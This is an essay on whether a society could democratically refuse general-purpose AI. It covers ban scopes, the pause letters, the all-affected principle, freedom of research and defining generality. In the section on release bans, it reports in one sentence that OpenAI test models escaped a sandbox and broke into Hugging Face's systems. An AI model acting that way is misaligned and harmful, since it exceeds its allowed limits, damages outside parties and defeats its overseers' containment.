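# How a society could decide not to build general-purpose AI

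## What it would mean to refuse general AI

General-purpose artificial intelligence, or general AI, is software that can do a wide range of unrelated tasks. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a demonstration video showed the model formatting a legal contract and building a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court, according to Fried's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Narrow AI does one task or serves one field. For example, AlphaFold, from the company Google DeepMind, is very good at predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its amino acids.

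Some campaigners, lawmakers and scholars hold that a society should be able to refuse general AI and keep narrow AI. They have in mind a democratic veto, a binding decision by the public, or by bodies that answer to it, to ban anyone from pursuing a given technology.

People who want to refuse general AI have a definite target, because the companies state their goal openly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that the company's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI means, roughly, AI that matches people across most mental tasks. OpenAI's charter, as reported in eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset*, defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The company also wants to give people a "personal AGI"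 for work and daily life, and its roadmap, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, leads to a system that does research by itself. Many leading companies aim to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people in nearly all mental tasks, within a decade, according to the preamble of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, so it is not a neutral source, but few in the industry would dispute this claim.

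### Pursuit, development and release

A veto could forbid the pursuit of general AI, meaning research aimed at it and the funding for that research. It could forbid development, meaning the building of a particular system. Or it could forbid only release, meaning that a company could build a system but not let outsiders use it. People often conflate these in public debate, though they differ greatly in cost and effect.

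The little government checking that exists happens at release. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI submitted Astra to the US government for review before launch, but that this review is voluntary and carries no power of prior approval, and that Europe has no pre-release check. A ban on release would be the easiest to write, since a product on sale is hard to hide, but it would not cover testing or a company's internal use of its models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed test environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, with no customer involved. A company can also profit from a model it never sells. Fortune credits an unreleased OpenAI system with solving the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

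A ban on development would cover both cases. It would also apply to work done at physical sites large enough for inspectors to find. The main step in building a general model is training, in which computers adjust the model using enormous amounts of data. Training Astra took more than 100,000 specialised chips at a site in Texas.

A ban on pursuing general AI would apply earlier, to grants, investors and university laboratories, and officials would have to sort research by its purpose. That is awkward because general and narrow AI often use the same techniques. Attention, the central method in today's language models, was also used in the second version of AlphaFold. A ban on pursuit strict enough to stop general AI early might well also stop some of the narrow AI that its supporters want to keep.

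### Veto, regulation, moratorium, pause

Regulation sets the terms on which people may build or sell something, while a veto withholds permission altogether. A moratorium falls between the two, as a ban meant to last until a set date or until a stated condition is met. A legislature or an electorate can impose one, and it acts as a veto until it ends. Its strength depends on what it takes to end it. If nobody can ever meet the condition, the moratorium is effectively permanent, and if a friendly official can declare the condition met without proper scrutiny, it amounts to a delay.

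A company's decision to pause its own training is different from a society's decision not to build general-purpose AI. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had halted parts of its AI training for two weeks, its first halt over safety, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). An internal policy had committed the company to stop once a model reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, and Astra had reached it. After the two weeks, OpenAI's largest planned runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) stayed on hold, while smaller runs, other research and product work continued. The company estimated that its new safeguards added about 20% to the computing needed for parts of training.

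The advantage of such a pause over law is that it can happen faster than any parliament acts. Under the new procedures, staff must stop the run at once if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. But OpenAI wrote the policy, judged whether its own model had crossed the line, chose which work to halt and will decide when to resume. Altman told Fortune that the company should neither train nor deploy models without a credible case that people can control them. He may be sincere, but his statement gives the public no way to hold him to it, and the public never had a say in whether the company should build such models.

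### From the 2023 letter to the 2025 Statement

The demand for a halt reached a wide public in March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause should include every key developer and be verifiable by outsiders, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to a pause quickly. The letter stated that it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general.

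Much of the letter concerns safety, but it also makes the democratic complaint that choices such as whether to build minds that might replace humanity "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". A footnote lists precedents for stopping, including human cloning and germline editing, which alters DNA in embryos, eggs or sperm in a way that descendants inherit. More than 31,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk, but no general pause followed.

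In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the letter did harm. He declined to sign it but was glad at the time that it existed. He now thinks he was wrong to be glad, because opponents have used it for years to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI. He also argues that it weakened a better statement, which the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published two months later, in May 2023. That statement was a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Altman signed it, as did the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two of OpenAI's main rivals. They could sign comfortably because it didn't commit anyone to stop anything.

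The Statement on Superintelligence falls between the two. The Future of Life Institute launched it on 22 October 2025, and Bloomberg reported it that day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Its signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would stay in place until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build such a system safely and keep it under control, and also "strong public buy-in".

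The open letter drew attention because of who signed it. The list in the institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), includes the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. It also includes a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pope's adviser on AI, two evangelical leaders, five Nobel laureates, a co-founder of Apple, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called this the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety and counted over 50,000 names. The institute's own pages give different later totals, 71,390 on one and 134,015 on another.

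People who sign petitions choose themselves, so neither number is a mandate. An opinion poll, which the institute also commissioned, is better evidence of what a population wants. The range of names shows that support is not confined to one party, but the demand had not won over the US government. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that the White House's science director had recently dismissed the existential risk of AI. The article discloses that its publisher receives money from the institute.

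Public buy-in is the more interesting of the two conditions for the idea of a veto, because it would let the public go on refusing even after every scientist was satisfied. The signatories of 2023 had wanted confidence that systems would be safe, with outside experts to audit them. The 2025 Statement does not specify who would judge whether either condition is met, and its supporters do not quite agree on what they signed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement of adequate safety measures. But a prohibition with conditions for lifting it is a moratorium in the usual sense, and possibly a very long one. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, would ever have passed such a test.

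Dean Ball, a policy writer who had advised the Trump White House on AI, had a sharper objection to the Statement's promise to lift the ban once superintelligence was proven safe. He could not see how existing research would continue in the meantime, and said he would have kept silent if the Statement had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. The difficulty is real, but its severity depends on what the ban covers. A ban on pursuing superintelligence may stop the research that could satisfy the scientists. The Statement's wording covers only development, which would allow much of that research to continue on systems that fall short of superintelligence.

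### Superintelligence or general AI

The Statement, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and many other current proposals target superintelligence. A reader who mistakes them for proposals to refuse general AI will badly misjudge what society would give up by adopting them.

In the Statement's preamble, superintelligence means AI that does far better than any human at "essentially all" mental tasks. The press release uses a looser definition, with "most" in place of "essentially all". Under either definition, a system that did every office job as well as a competent professional would still be legal. A ban of this kind would not affect today's chatbots, and arguably would not affect AGI either. Mowshowitz argues that the Statement's loudest critics tend to believe superintelligence is many years off, and that if they are right, a reasonable version of the ban would barely affect the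 industry for years. Society would give up the benefits of superintelligence, which might be great but which nobody has yet.

Refusing general AI means giving up things that people already use, along with whatever the next models would add. The signatories quoted in the press release mostly overlook this. They contrast superintelligence with controllable tools for medicine, energy or education, and don't mention the general-purpose assistants in between. One of them, a former White House official, refers to AGI throughout, as though it were the same as superintelligence.

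There is still a case for the wider ban. Some of the harms that worried the signatories of 2023, such as the automation of fulfilling work and a flood of machine-made propaganda, do not require superintelligence. Developers are also approaching superintelligence by steadily improving general models, so a law that bans only superintelligence depends on somebody recognising in time when further improvement would be unsafe.

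### What is left to refuse

Few technologies have reached so many people so fast as general AI. In July 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI said it had more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Press.pl's *OpenAI* gives a newer figure of about 1.2 billion people a week.

The claim that AGI has arrived goes back to a press briefing on 3 September 2026, at which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, presented Astra. According to Forlini's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026), he told reporters, "It's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and added that anyone who wanted to call Astra the first AGI model would be reasonable too. Fried reports that he ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." Brockman was giving a personal opinion, and he left it to users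 to decide. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) notes that OpenAI is not officially calling Astra AGI.

He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted from the trade press in Siegler 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term. An earlier contract between OpenAI and Microsoft attached consequences to the arrival of AGI, but Brockman told reporters that the term no longer triggers anything. Two companies with strong incentives to define the term, and ample legal help, ended up doing without it. Legislators should note that if a ban on "AGI" had been in force on the day of that briefing, OpenAI would have been supplying customers with an illegal product on Brockman's view, and a legal one on the company's official position.

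General AI, in the plain sense of AI that does many unrelated tasks, has existed for some years. Whether Astra amounts to AGI depends on the definition and on tests of generality, and the claim of an executive with a commercial interest in the model does not settle it. Either way, a society that took up the question now would be deciding about something that at least partly exists already.

A society could still refuse further advance and hold general models at about their present level. Such a limit can become outdated, however. The 2023 letter proposed one at GPT-4, and every leading model of 2026 has passed it. A society could also refuse certain abilities. Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws without human guidance, and OpenAI offers its strongest hacking functions only to selected partners, while the ordinary version refuses such requests. But this only restricts access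 to the ability, which is still in the model. A law against the ability itself would have to prevent developers from creating it, which would be hard because abilities in general models often emerge from training without anyone planning them. Most drastically, a society could withdraw the systems already in use. Only this would refuse general AI in the full sense, but it would take a familiar tool away from a billion people, many of them voters.

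### What a veto has to settle

Before a ban on general AI could bind anyone, its supporters would have to show that the public has the right to impose one. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, complains that nobody building these systems has asked humanity whether it agrees. The companies can reply that a billion people chose to use their systems, though people who use one model have not thereby agreed to the next. At least some people inside the industry have taken seriously the possibility that the public might refuse. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, remembers hearing there that the company had to "sell the public on AGI", since people might otherwise get angry and not let it go ahead.

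A society that refuses general AI also needs to define it. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered Ball that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair reply for a campaign, but child labour laws had to specify ages and hours, and a law on AI will need similarly specific terms.

Somebody must also have the authority to decide. "Strong public buy-in" could mean a series of polls, a referendum, an act of parliament or a decision by a citizens' assembly (a group chosen by lot to hear evidence and deliberate), and these might well produce different results. The legal form matters too, because a permanent prohibition, a moratorium and a treaty bind different people and end in different ways.

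The last issue is enforcement, which opponents of the Statement have pressed hardest. Ball and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, argue that only a world body with practically unchecked power could stop everyone from building superintelligence, and that such a body would be worse than the risk. Others in the exchange Mowshowitz records replied that states already ban technologies they consider unsafe without such a body. But those bans have seldom had to restrain companies and governments that feared their rivals would develop the technology first.

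## Establishing whether the public has the right to refuse

The argument that the public may refuse general AI has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The companies pursuing general AI impose grave risks on everyone.
2. People who bear a grave risk have a claim to a say in whether anyone runs it.
3. No private body has a mandate to go ahead without that say.
4. Therefore a fair public decision may stop the pursuit.

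The conclusion is about whether the public has the authority to refuse general-purpose AI, not whether it should. A person can accept it and still vote against a ban, just as someone can oppose a tax without doubting parliament's right to levy it.

### Whether the pursuit endangers everyone

Some of the better evidence for the first premise comes from the heads of AI companies. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for models to improve more slowly. Within hours Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) reports these statements and adds that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked Washington to back an international slowdown. Executives seldom warn the public about their own product, which makes the warnings somewhat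 more credible, although a leading company might also benefit from a slowdown that its rivals had to join.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) is much more sceptical. It describes talk of extinction as "wishful worries", imagined threats that draw attention away from present problems, and argues that such talk helps to justify leaving control of AGI with a few people. That may well explain why a company would exaggerate, but a warning can serve the speaker's interests and still be true. After the paper was published, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The break-in was far less serious than extinction, but it is a present problem, and it affected a company outside OpenAI.

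Nobody can reliably quantify the larger risk. The premise doesn't require that, but it does require more than a bare possibility, since almost any invention could conceivably end in disaster. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026) argues that because the long-term evolutionary value of general intelligence is an open question, the people who want to build more of it should have to show that the risks are manageable. The paper's evolutionary reasoning is speculative, but this burden of proof can be justified without it, because regulators already expect the makers of drugs and aircraft to show that their products are safe. The paper explicitly states that none of this entails prohibition.

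### Who has a claim to a say

The second premise is a version of what political theorists call the all-affected principle, that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces it to the maxim "What touches all similarly must be approved by all" in the Codex of Justinian, a compilation of Roman law. The paper's example comes from a Neal Stephenson novel in which a billionaire cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere from an enormous gun in Texas. Some regions get milder weather and others get worse storms. Texas is indifferent, the federal government is unaware, and people elsewhere have no democratic way to object, though under the all-affected principle the whole world should have a say.

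A company training a very powerful model resembles the billionaire, except that his sulphur certainly changes the weather everywhere, while the effects of the next model are uncertain, so it isn't obvious in advance who counts as affected. According to a reader's summary, *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), by the political theorist Robert Goodin, points out that an electorate can't consist of the people a decision actually affects, because who is affected depends on what the electorate decides. Goodin proposed including everyone whom any possible outcome could affect. Under that rule, people could vote on general AI without first having to prove that it is dangerous.

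Goodin's reading of the principle leads to an electorate without limits. He concluded that the ideal would give "virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". He did not think this feasible, and settled for international law that would compensate people for losses caused by other countries' decisions. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, and concludes that the principle therefore can't set the boundaries of an electorate, which is what its supporters wanted it to do. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* objects that the principle's supporters have not specified what is wrong with being affected. A baker who opens a shop next door to another may ruin him, but few people think the first baker owed the second a vote.

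Mark Warren's *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* offers a narrower version, which bases a person's claim to a say on their essential interests in developing themselves and governing their own lives. By this standard, a person whose life is at risk has a strong claim to a say about general AI, a person who may lose all prospect of work probably has one, and a person who only dislikes chatbots has none. The argument for a right to refuse needs only this narrow version, if the first premise holds.

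The main rival to Goodin's principle would give a say to everyone whom a law binds, rather than everyone it affects. He illustrates the difference with a fishing quota, which binds only domestic boats but affects everyone who fishes the same stock. A national ban on general AI would likewise bind local developers but also affect patients and customers abroad. Within one country, the two principles would give a say to mostly the same people, since most adults who would live under the ban can already vote, but they differ on whether foreigners should have a say.

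Neither principle specifies how much influence people must have when they are given a say. *The Right to AI* (2025), for example, argues that citizens have a right to deliberate on how AI systems use data, what objectives the systems have and how people can seek redress. A society could grant that right without ever asking whether anyone should build the systems.

### Whether a company needs a mandate

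Anthropic trains its Claude models using a published "constitution", a set of rules that tells them to give the company's instructions more weight than those of users or of businesses that use Claude. In *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) acknowledges that the effort is serious but argues that "intellectual labor does not confer democratic authority". Publishing the rules makes them transparent, which Abiri argues does not by itself make them legitimate. Safety testing has the same problem. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators close access to their systems, but Landemore and Tang note that these evaluators would judge the companies against thresholds the companies define.

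*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines how company leaders come to seem the natural people to decide. It analyses two essays about the future of AI, one by Amodei, and finds that both treat risks as obstacles on the way to a good future, never as reasons to stop. Neither essay mentions competitors, revenue or obligations to investors.

The companies can reasonably answer that people in a free society don't usually need a mandate to act. A novelist can write a book without asking the public first. Goodin himself holds, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, that democratic majorities may not intrude on a private sphere, though he leaves its boundaries to others. A company that trains a model has a claim to act freely until its activity endangers other people, so the third premise depends heavily on the first. Supporters of a veto therefore need to make the case about risk, since other companies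 also operate without a mandate.

If the risk is grave, however, freedom to act is no longer a sufficient answer. A defender of the companies might then argue that legislatures have permitted general AI by knowing about it for years and leaving it legal. That argument has some merit, but legislatures can still withdraw their permission by passing a law.

### Experts and citizens

Someone could accept all three premises and still want experts to make the decision. The political scientist Robert Dahl, who also gave the all-affected principle its best-known modern wording, answered this view in *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl, 1985), a lecture in Chile that summarised his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*. He argued against guardianship, Plato's idea that a small class with superior knowledge and virtue should rule. Dahl chose nuclear weapons because they seemed to offer the best case for guardianship,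 being both technically difficult and enormously consequential. He mentioned the regulation of DNA research as another problem of this kind.

Dahl argued first that nuclear policy involves moral choices, such as whether a country may risk a nuclear war to deter one, and that weapons experts have no special competence in making them. He added that their training might even dull their moral sense. He then described some of their technical mistakes. American planners put several warheads on each missile, the Soviet Union did the same, as critics had predicted, and arms control became harder. By the time Dahl spoke, the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides return to single warheads. As late as 1982, the centre responsible for warning of a nuclear attack on North America had no reliable emergency power supply.

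His most useful argument for the AI debate concerns risk. He borrowed an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a flu will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both would save 200 people on average, and most people pick the certain one. When researchers describe the same two programmes in different words, most people pick the gamble, and sophisticated respondents switch as readily as naive ones.

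Dahl then imagined two nuclear strategies. The first makes war unlikely, but a war would kill practically every American. The second makes war more likely, but a war would kill about a quarter of them. He gave no probabilities, so suppose that the chance of war is 5% under the first strategy and 20% under the second. The expected loss is then about 5% of the population in both cases. Someone who thinks the end of a whole society is far worse than the sum of the individual deaths will prefer the second strategy, and no expert can show that this is a mistake. The choice about general AI is similar, except that it also involves large benefits. Engineers can tell the public what a model does and perhaps how likely it is to escape control, but not how much risk of catastrophe a faster cure for cancer is worth.

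This argument supports the public's right to decide more than its ability to decide well. Dahl accepted that policy needs specialised knowledge that most people will never have, and he did not object to delegating decisions to experts as long as the people could take the authority back. He answered the worry that voters make mistakes by saying that every regime makes them, that undemocratic leaders had made the century's worst, and that people learn from their own. That last point holds only for mistakes people survive. A society could repeal a ban it came to regret, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. That is a reason for caution about building general-purpose AI, although delay is also irreversible for patients who die waiting for a treatment. The flu example is also a reason not to rely on a single ballot, since the wording of the question might decide the result.

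### Choosing the goals of research

The philosopher Philip Kitcher asked what research a democracy should pursue. Kitcher's *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) rejects the view that scientists should choose their questions free of moral and political judgement. He also rejects "vulgar democracy", in which research simply follows whatever most citizens happen to want, and which could result in "a tyranny of the ignorant", as American Scientist puts it in a review. His alternative is "well-ordered science", which Jamieson (2002), in *Science's Social Responsibility*, sets out step by step:

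- People with different preferences learn about the possible research and about each other's needs, revise their preferences, and try to agree on which problems matter most.
- Impartial experts estimate the chances that research would solve those problems.
- A disinterested arbitrator draws up several possible research agendas.
- The group votes on which agenda best reflects the community's wishes.

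Nobody has to carry out this procedure. Science is well-ordered if its agenda matches the one the procedure would have produced. A real referendum on general AI would therefore matter to Kitcher mainly as evidence of what informed people would choose, and it might be poor evidence if the campaign were hasty.

The ideal has had a mixed reception. Jamieson suspects that Kitcher expects the deliberators to share his views, but they might abandon particle physics, or accept a slight harm to the very worst off in return for great benefits to everybody else. Similarly, they might well choose to build general AI. *Kitcher on well-ordered science* argues that neither Kitcher's reasons nor the traditional arguments for democracy justify the ideal at all. In *Philip Kitcher, Science in a Democratic Society*, a review of a later book by Kitcher, Richardson complains that he seems unwilling to let actual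 citizens settle public goals, and argues that representative bodies need the power to decide. Richardson's objection is probably the most serious for a veto, because a hypothetical conversation can't bind a company.

Kitcher also considered research that society might do better without. His main example is the search for natural differences in ability between races or sexes. He describes a situation in which the evidence will probably be indecisive, but the public will read it as proof of inferiority. That belief will harm people who are already worse off, while evidence of equality would hardly help them. He argues that scientists ought not to do the research in those conditions, and that they can't appeal to a right to free inquiry if exercising it would unfairly add to the burdens of the disadvantaged. Yet he calls a ban "a further, illegitimate, step". He objects on the practical grounds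 that a ban would suggest the state was hiding an unwelcome truth and would let the researchers present themselves as heirs of Galileo.

Opponents of an AI ban can't rely on this conclusion, because the reason for it doesn't apply to general AI. In Kitcher's example, the harm comes from what people believe, and a ban would strengthen the belief. General AI would cause harm mainly through what the machine did or what people did with it, and banning it wouldn't make it more dangerous. Kitcher also discusses a purely destructive case, research showing how to make a colossal bomb from ordinary groceries, and thinks that even the firmest believers in free inquiry might agree not to pursue it. General AI falls somewhere between these examples, since it could do grave physical harm but also has many good uses.

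*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) challenges the goal more directly, arguing that AGI is a poor aim for researchers to organise their work around. Its 16 authors include academics and staff of Google and Hugging Face. The paper points out that people use the term as if they agreed on its meaning, when the definitions conflict and contain judgements about what is valuable. For example, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as systems able to generate $100 billion in profits, which is far from the definition in OpenAI's own charter. The paper also describes a "generality debt", which builds up when developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. It recommends pursuing many specific goals at once and giving a larger part to other disciplines and to the communities that the technology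 affects.

They concede that better definitions might solve the problem. But they argue that people like AGI as a goal because it is single and unifying, which conflicts with having many specific goals, and that the term now carries too much cultural weight for a careful definition to settle its meaning. Their worry about hype is weaker than it was in 2025, now that an OpenAI system has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, but their point about values is as strong as before. If the choice of AGI as a goal depends on economic and political judgements, AI researchers have no special right to make it for everyone else.

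However, the paper doesn't propose a legal ban. It is written for researchers, and a state ban on one goal would fit poorly with its pluralism.

### Freedom of research

Researchers can object that a ban violates their legal freedom. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a UN treaty, obliges governments to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". The UN largely ignored this clause for decades, according to *The origin and contested meaning of freedom*. In 2020, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights interpreted it in General Comment No. 25, which guides governments but does not itself bind them. The Global Campus of Human Rights' *A Very Short Introduction to General Comment No. 25* explains that a state may limit the right only by law, only in ways compatible with the nature of the right, and only to promote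 the general welfare in a democratic society. A properly enacted ban would meet the first condition, and its supporters could plausibly argue that it meets the other two, especially if the rest of computer science stayed free. The United States, where most of the leading companies are based, has never ratified the covenant and so isn't bound by it.

Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights declares that scientific research "shall be free of constraint". But another article allows the EU to limit Charter rights by law if the limit is proportionate, serves a general interest and leaves the essence of the right intact.

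In the United States, the First Amendment protects speech, but the Supreme Court has never squarely decided whether it protects experiments, let alone the training of an AI model. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code. But under *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the government may regulate conduct that is partly expressive if the regulation serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing expression and restricts no more speech than necessary. A limit on the computing used for training would have a reasonable chance of passing that test, but a ban on publishing papers about general AI would look like censorship and would probably fail.

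Many legal systems accept limits on the methods of research more readily than limits on its aims. Under the UN committee's comment, for instance, states may restrict the research process to protect the dignity, integrity and consent of the people involved, but they must meet a strict burden of justification to restrict the content of research. Even the firmest believers in free inquiry whom Kitcher describes agree that no scientist may repeat the experiments of the Nazi doctors or the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left black men with syphilis untreated. A rule against a method protects identifiable people from a harm that a court can examine, and other scientists can still pursue the same question by safer means. Officials who ban an aim have to decide what people may try to find out, and the ban closes every route to the answer. Governments have a bad record of making that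 decision, and Galileo's case is an often-cited example.

Longino observes in *Science and the Common Good* that Kitcher would put the agenda and applications of science under public control, but not its methods. The usual legal emphasis is nearly the reverse, so a campaigner who relies on Kitcher in court may not succeed.

A ban on general AI has features of both a rule about methods and a rule about aims. A limit on very large training runs resembles a rule about methods, since it concerns a physical activity that may be dangerous in itself. But if the law closes every practical way of building general AI, it in effect forbids the aim. Weapons law may be a better comparison, since it lets physicists study nuclear fission but forbids most people to build a bomb. General AI is largely an engineering goal, and people could go on studying how intelligence works without building it. On this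 view, a ban on release is the easiest to defend, and a ban on development is defensible if the claim of danger is well supported. A ban on pursuit is the hardest to defend, because it would affect theory, grants and publications that harm nobody by themselves.

### Patients and poorer countries

Article 15, which protects researchers, also gives everyone a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, and *New CESCR General Comment 25 Analyzes Right to Scientific Progress* explains that the UN committee reads this right broadly. People who would lose benefits from a ban therefore have a legal claim as well as an ethical one. Any estimate of how much they would lose depends on forecasts. In the essay that *The Compulsory Imaginary* analyses, Amodei guesses that powerful AI could deliver "the next 50–100 years of biological progress in 5–10 years". If he is right, a ten-year ban would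 lead to an enormous number of deaths that AI could have helped prevent.

Amodei calls this a guess, and his company sells the technology. Medical forecasts also have an uneven record. In 2001 Kitcher tempered promises about the Human Genome Project by pointing out that scientists had understood the molecular basis of sickle-cell anaemia for half a century without finding a successful strategy for tackling it. Yet in 2023 regulators approved a gene-editing treatment for the disease, so the knowledge did eventually help patients who lived long enough to receive it. A fair estimate of the benefits lost to a ban should discount company executives' promises but not dismiss them entirely.

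A supporter of the ban can add that patients also bear the risks of general AI, and that narrow tools might deliver part of the medical benefit, though how much is disputed. Neither point removes the patients' claim, because a person who is dying now may reasonably accept a danger that a healthy person would refuse.

Poorer countries have a similar claim and less power to press it. According to Richardson, Kitcher holds that everyone's basic interests should count equally and that research should give priority to the neglected diseases of the world's poor. His argument against harmful research also relies on the principle that nobody should make the worst off even worse off. Supporters of refusal have to apply that principle to the benefits people would lose as well as to the harms of AI. If general models would bring medical advice or teaching to places with few doctors and teachers, a ban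 by rich countries may violate it.

### A vote of 55 to 45

Suppose a country holds a fair referendum on whether to forbid the development of any general model more capable than those already in use. Eleven million people vote for the ban and nine million vote against it.

The losing side might first ask whether the votes should have counted equally. *The All Affected Principle* (Angell and Huseby) discusses a rule that weights each vote by how much the decision affects the voter. If the average supporter of the ban has a stake of 1, the nine million opponents would outweigh the eleven million supporters once the average opponent's stake exceeded about 1.22. Opponents might plausibly claim that much if many of them were seriously ill. But if the danger is that everyone dies, every voter's life is at stake, and the differences between voters' stakes shrink. The weighting would matter far more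 if the main danger were lost jobs, which would affect some people much worse than others.

Goodin doubts that anyone could measure voters' stakes accurately, because voters would exaggerate them. He defends equal votes by arguing that elected representatives decide many matters, and people's stakes roughly balance out across them. He admits that this defence works less well for a single-purpose body, such as a school board. It also works badly for a single referendum, which is a reason to prefer that a parliament decide on general AI, since it decides many other matters too.

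The minority can't reasonably demand a veto, because nine million people would then expose eleven million others to a danger that those eleven million had voted to refuse. It can demand that the law go no further than the danger requires, that its members stay free to publish and to campaign for repeal, and that the majority justify the ban in a way that answers the minority's objections. Patients in the minority could also ask for more public money for research into their diseases, and developers could ask for time to wind down their work.

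If the result were reversed and 55% voted to go ahead, what the other 45% were owed would depend on how the second premise is read. If it gives people only a claim to a say, the 45% have had theirs and must live with the risk. If it gives each person a right not to face a grave risk without consenting, a single dissenter could stop the project and the vote was pointless. A democratic veto needs the first reading, which also allows the public to accept general AI. Campaigners who would respect only a refusal are relying on some other principle, perhaps that nobody may risk human survival even if voters approve.

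Foreigners had no vote in either case. Dahl told of a Latin American friend who suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results affected them so much. Fung and Gray think the seeming absurdity of such suggestions may turn out to be a strength of the all-affected principle. How much foreigners can demand depends on which country has voted. If a small country without AI companies refuses, almost nobody abroad will notice, but a refusal by the United States would change what a large part of the world could use.

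Goodin would create a higher tier of government only for matters that cross borders, and let everyone affected by those matters vote. No such body exists, so what remains is his older suggestion of compensating those affected. Poorer countries might ask the refusing country to keep its existing models available and to share the results of its medical research. They would have a weaker case for demanding that it keep building, because declining to make something for other people is usually a lesser wrong than endangering them. A country that keeps building also decides for others, and it could hardly compensate them for human extinction. Refusal by one country may achieve little if its rivals keep building.

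Later generations can't vote, and philosophers disagree about whether they have claims at all. Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that people cannot affect those who will live several generations from now, so the all-affected principle does not require including them. A well-known argument of Derek Parfit's leads to a similar conclusion. A large policy change alters who meets whom and which children are born, so the people who exist later can't complain that it made them worse off, since without it they would never have existed. Many readers will find this unconvincing, and it doesn't apply to today's children, who already exist, have no vote and will live with the decision longest. They can demand that voters leave them able to reverse it. Even a ban entrenched in a constitution would leave them more choice than a catastrophe would, but a ban that an ordinary majority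 can repeal would better meet their demand.

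## Drawing the line between general and narrow AI

The voters in the imaginary referendum had to decide whether to ban new general models. Before a court could apply such a ban, somebody would have to say which models are general. A test can fail by outlawing a narrow tool that the voters meant to keep or by leaving a general system legal. Officials can apply some tests to a plan, but others need a finished model, which is too late for a ban on development.

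Most proposals use one of five tests: how broad a model's abilities are, how much computing went into it, whether it combines several worrying properties, whether it has particular dangerous abilities, or what its developer says it is for.

### Breadth of ability

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed test of breadth. It defines AGI as a system whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. One of its 33 authors, Max Tegmark, told Dean Ball that people could demand a ban before anyone had defined its terms.

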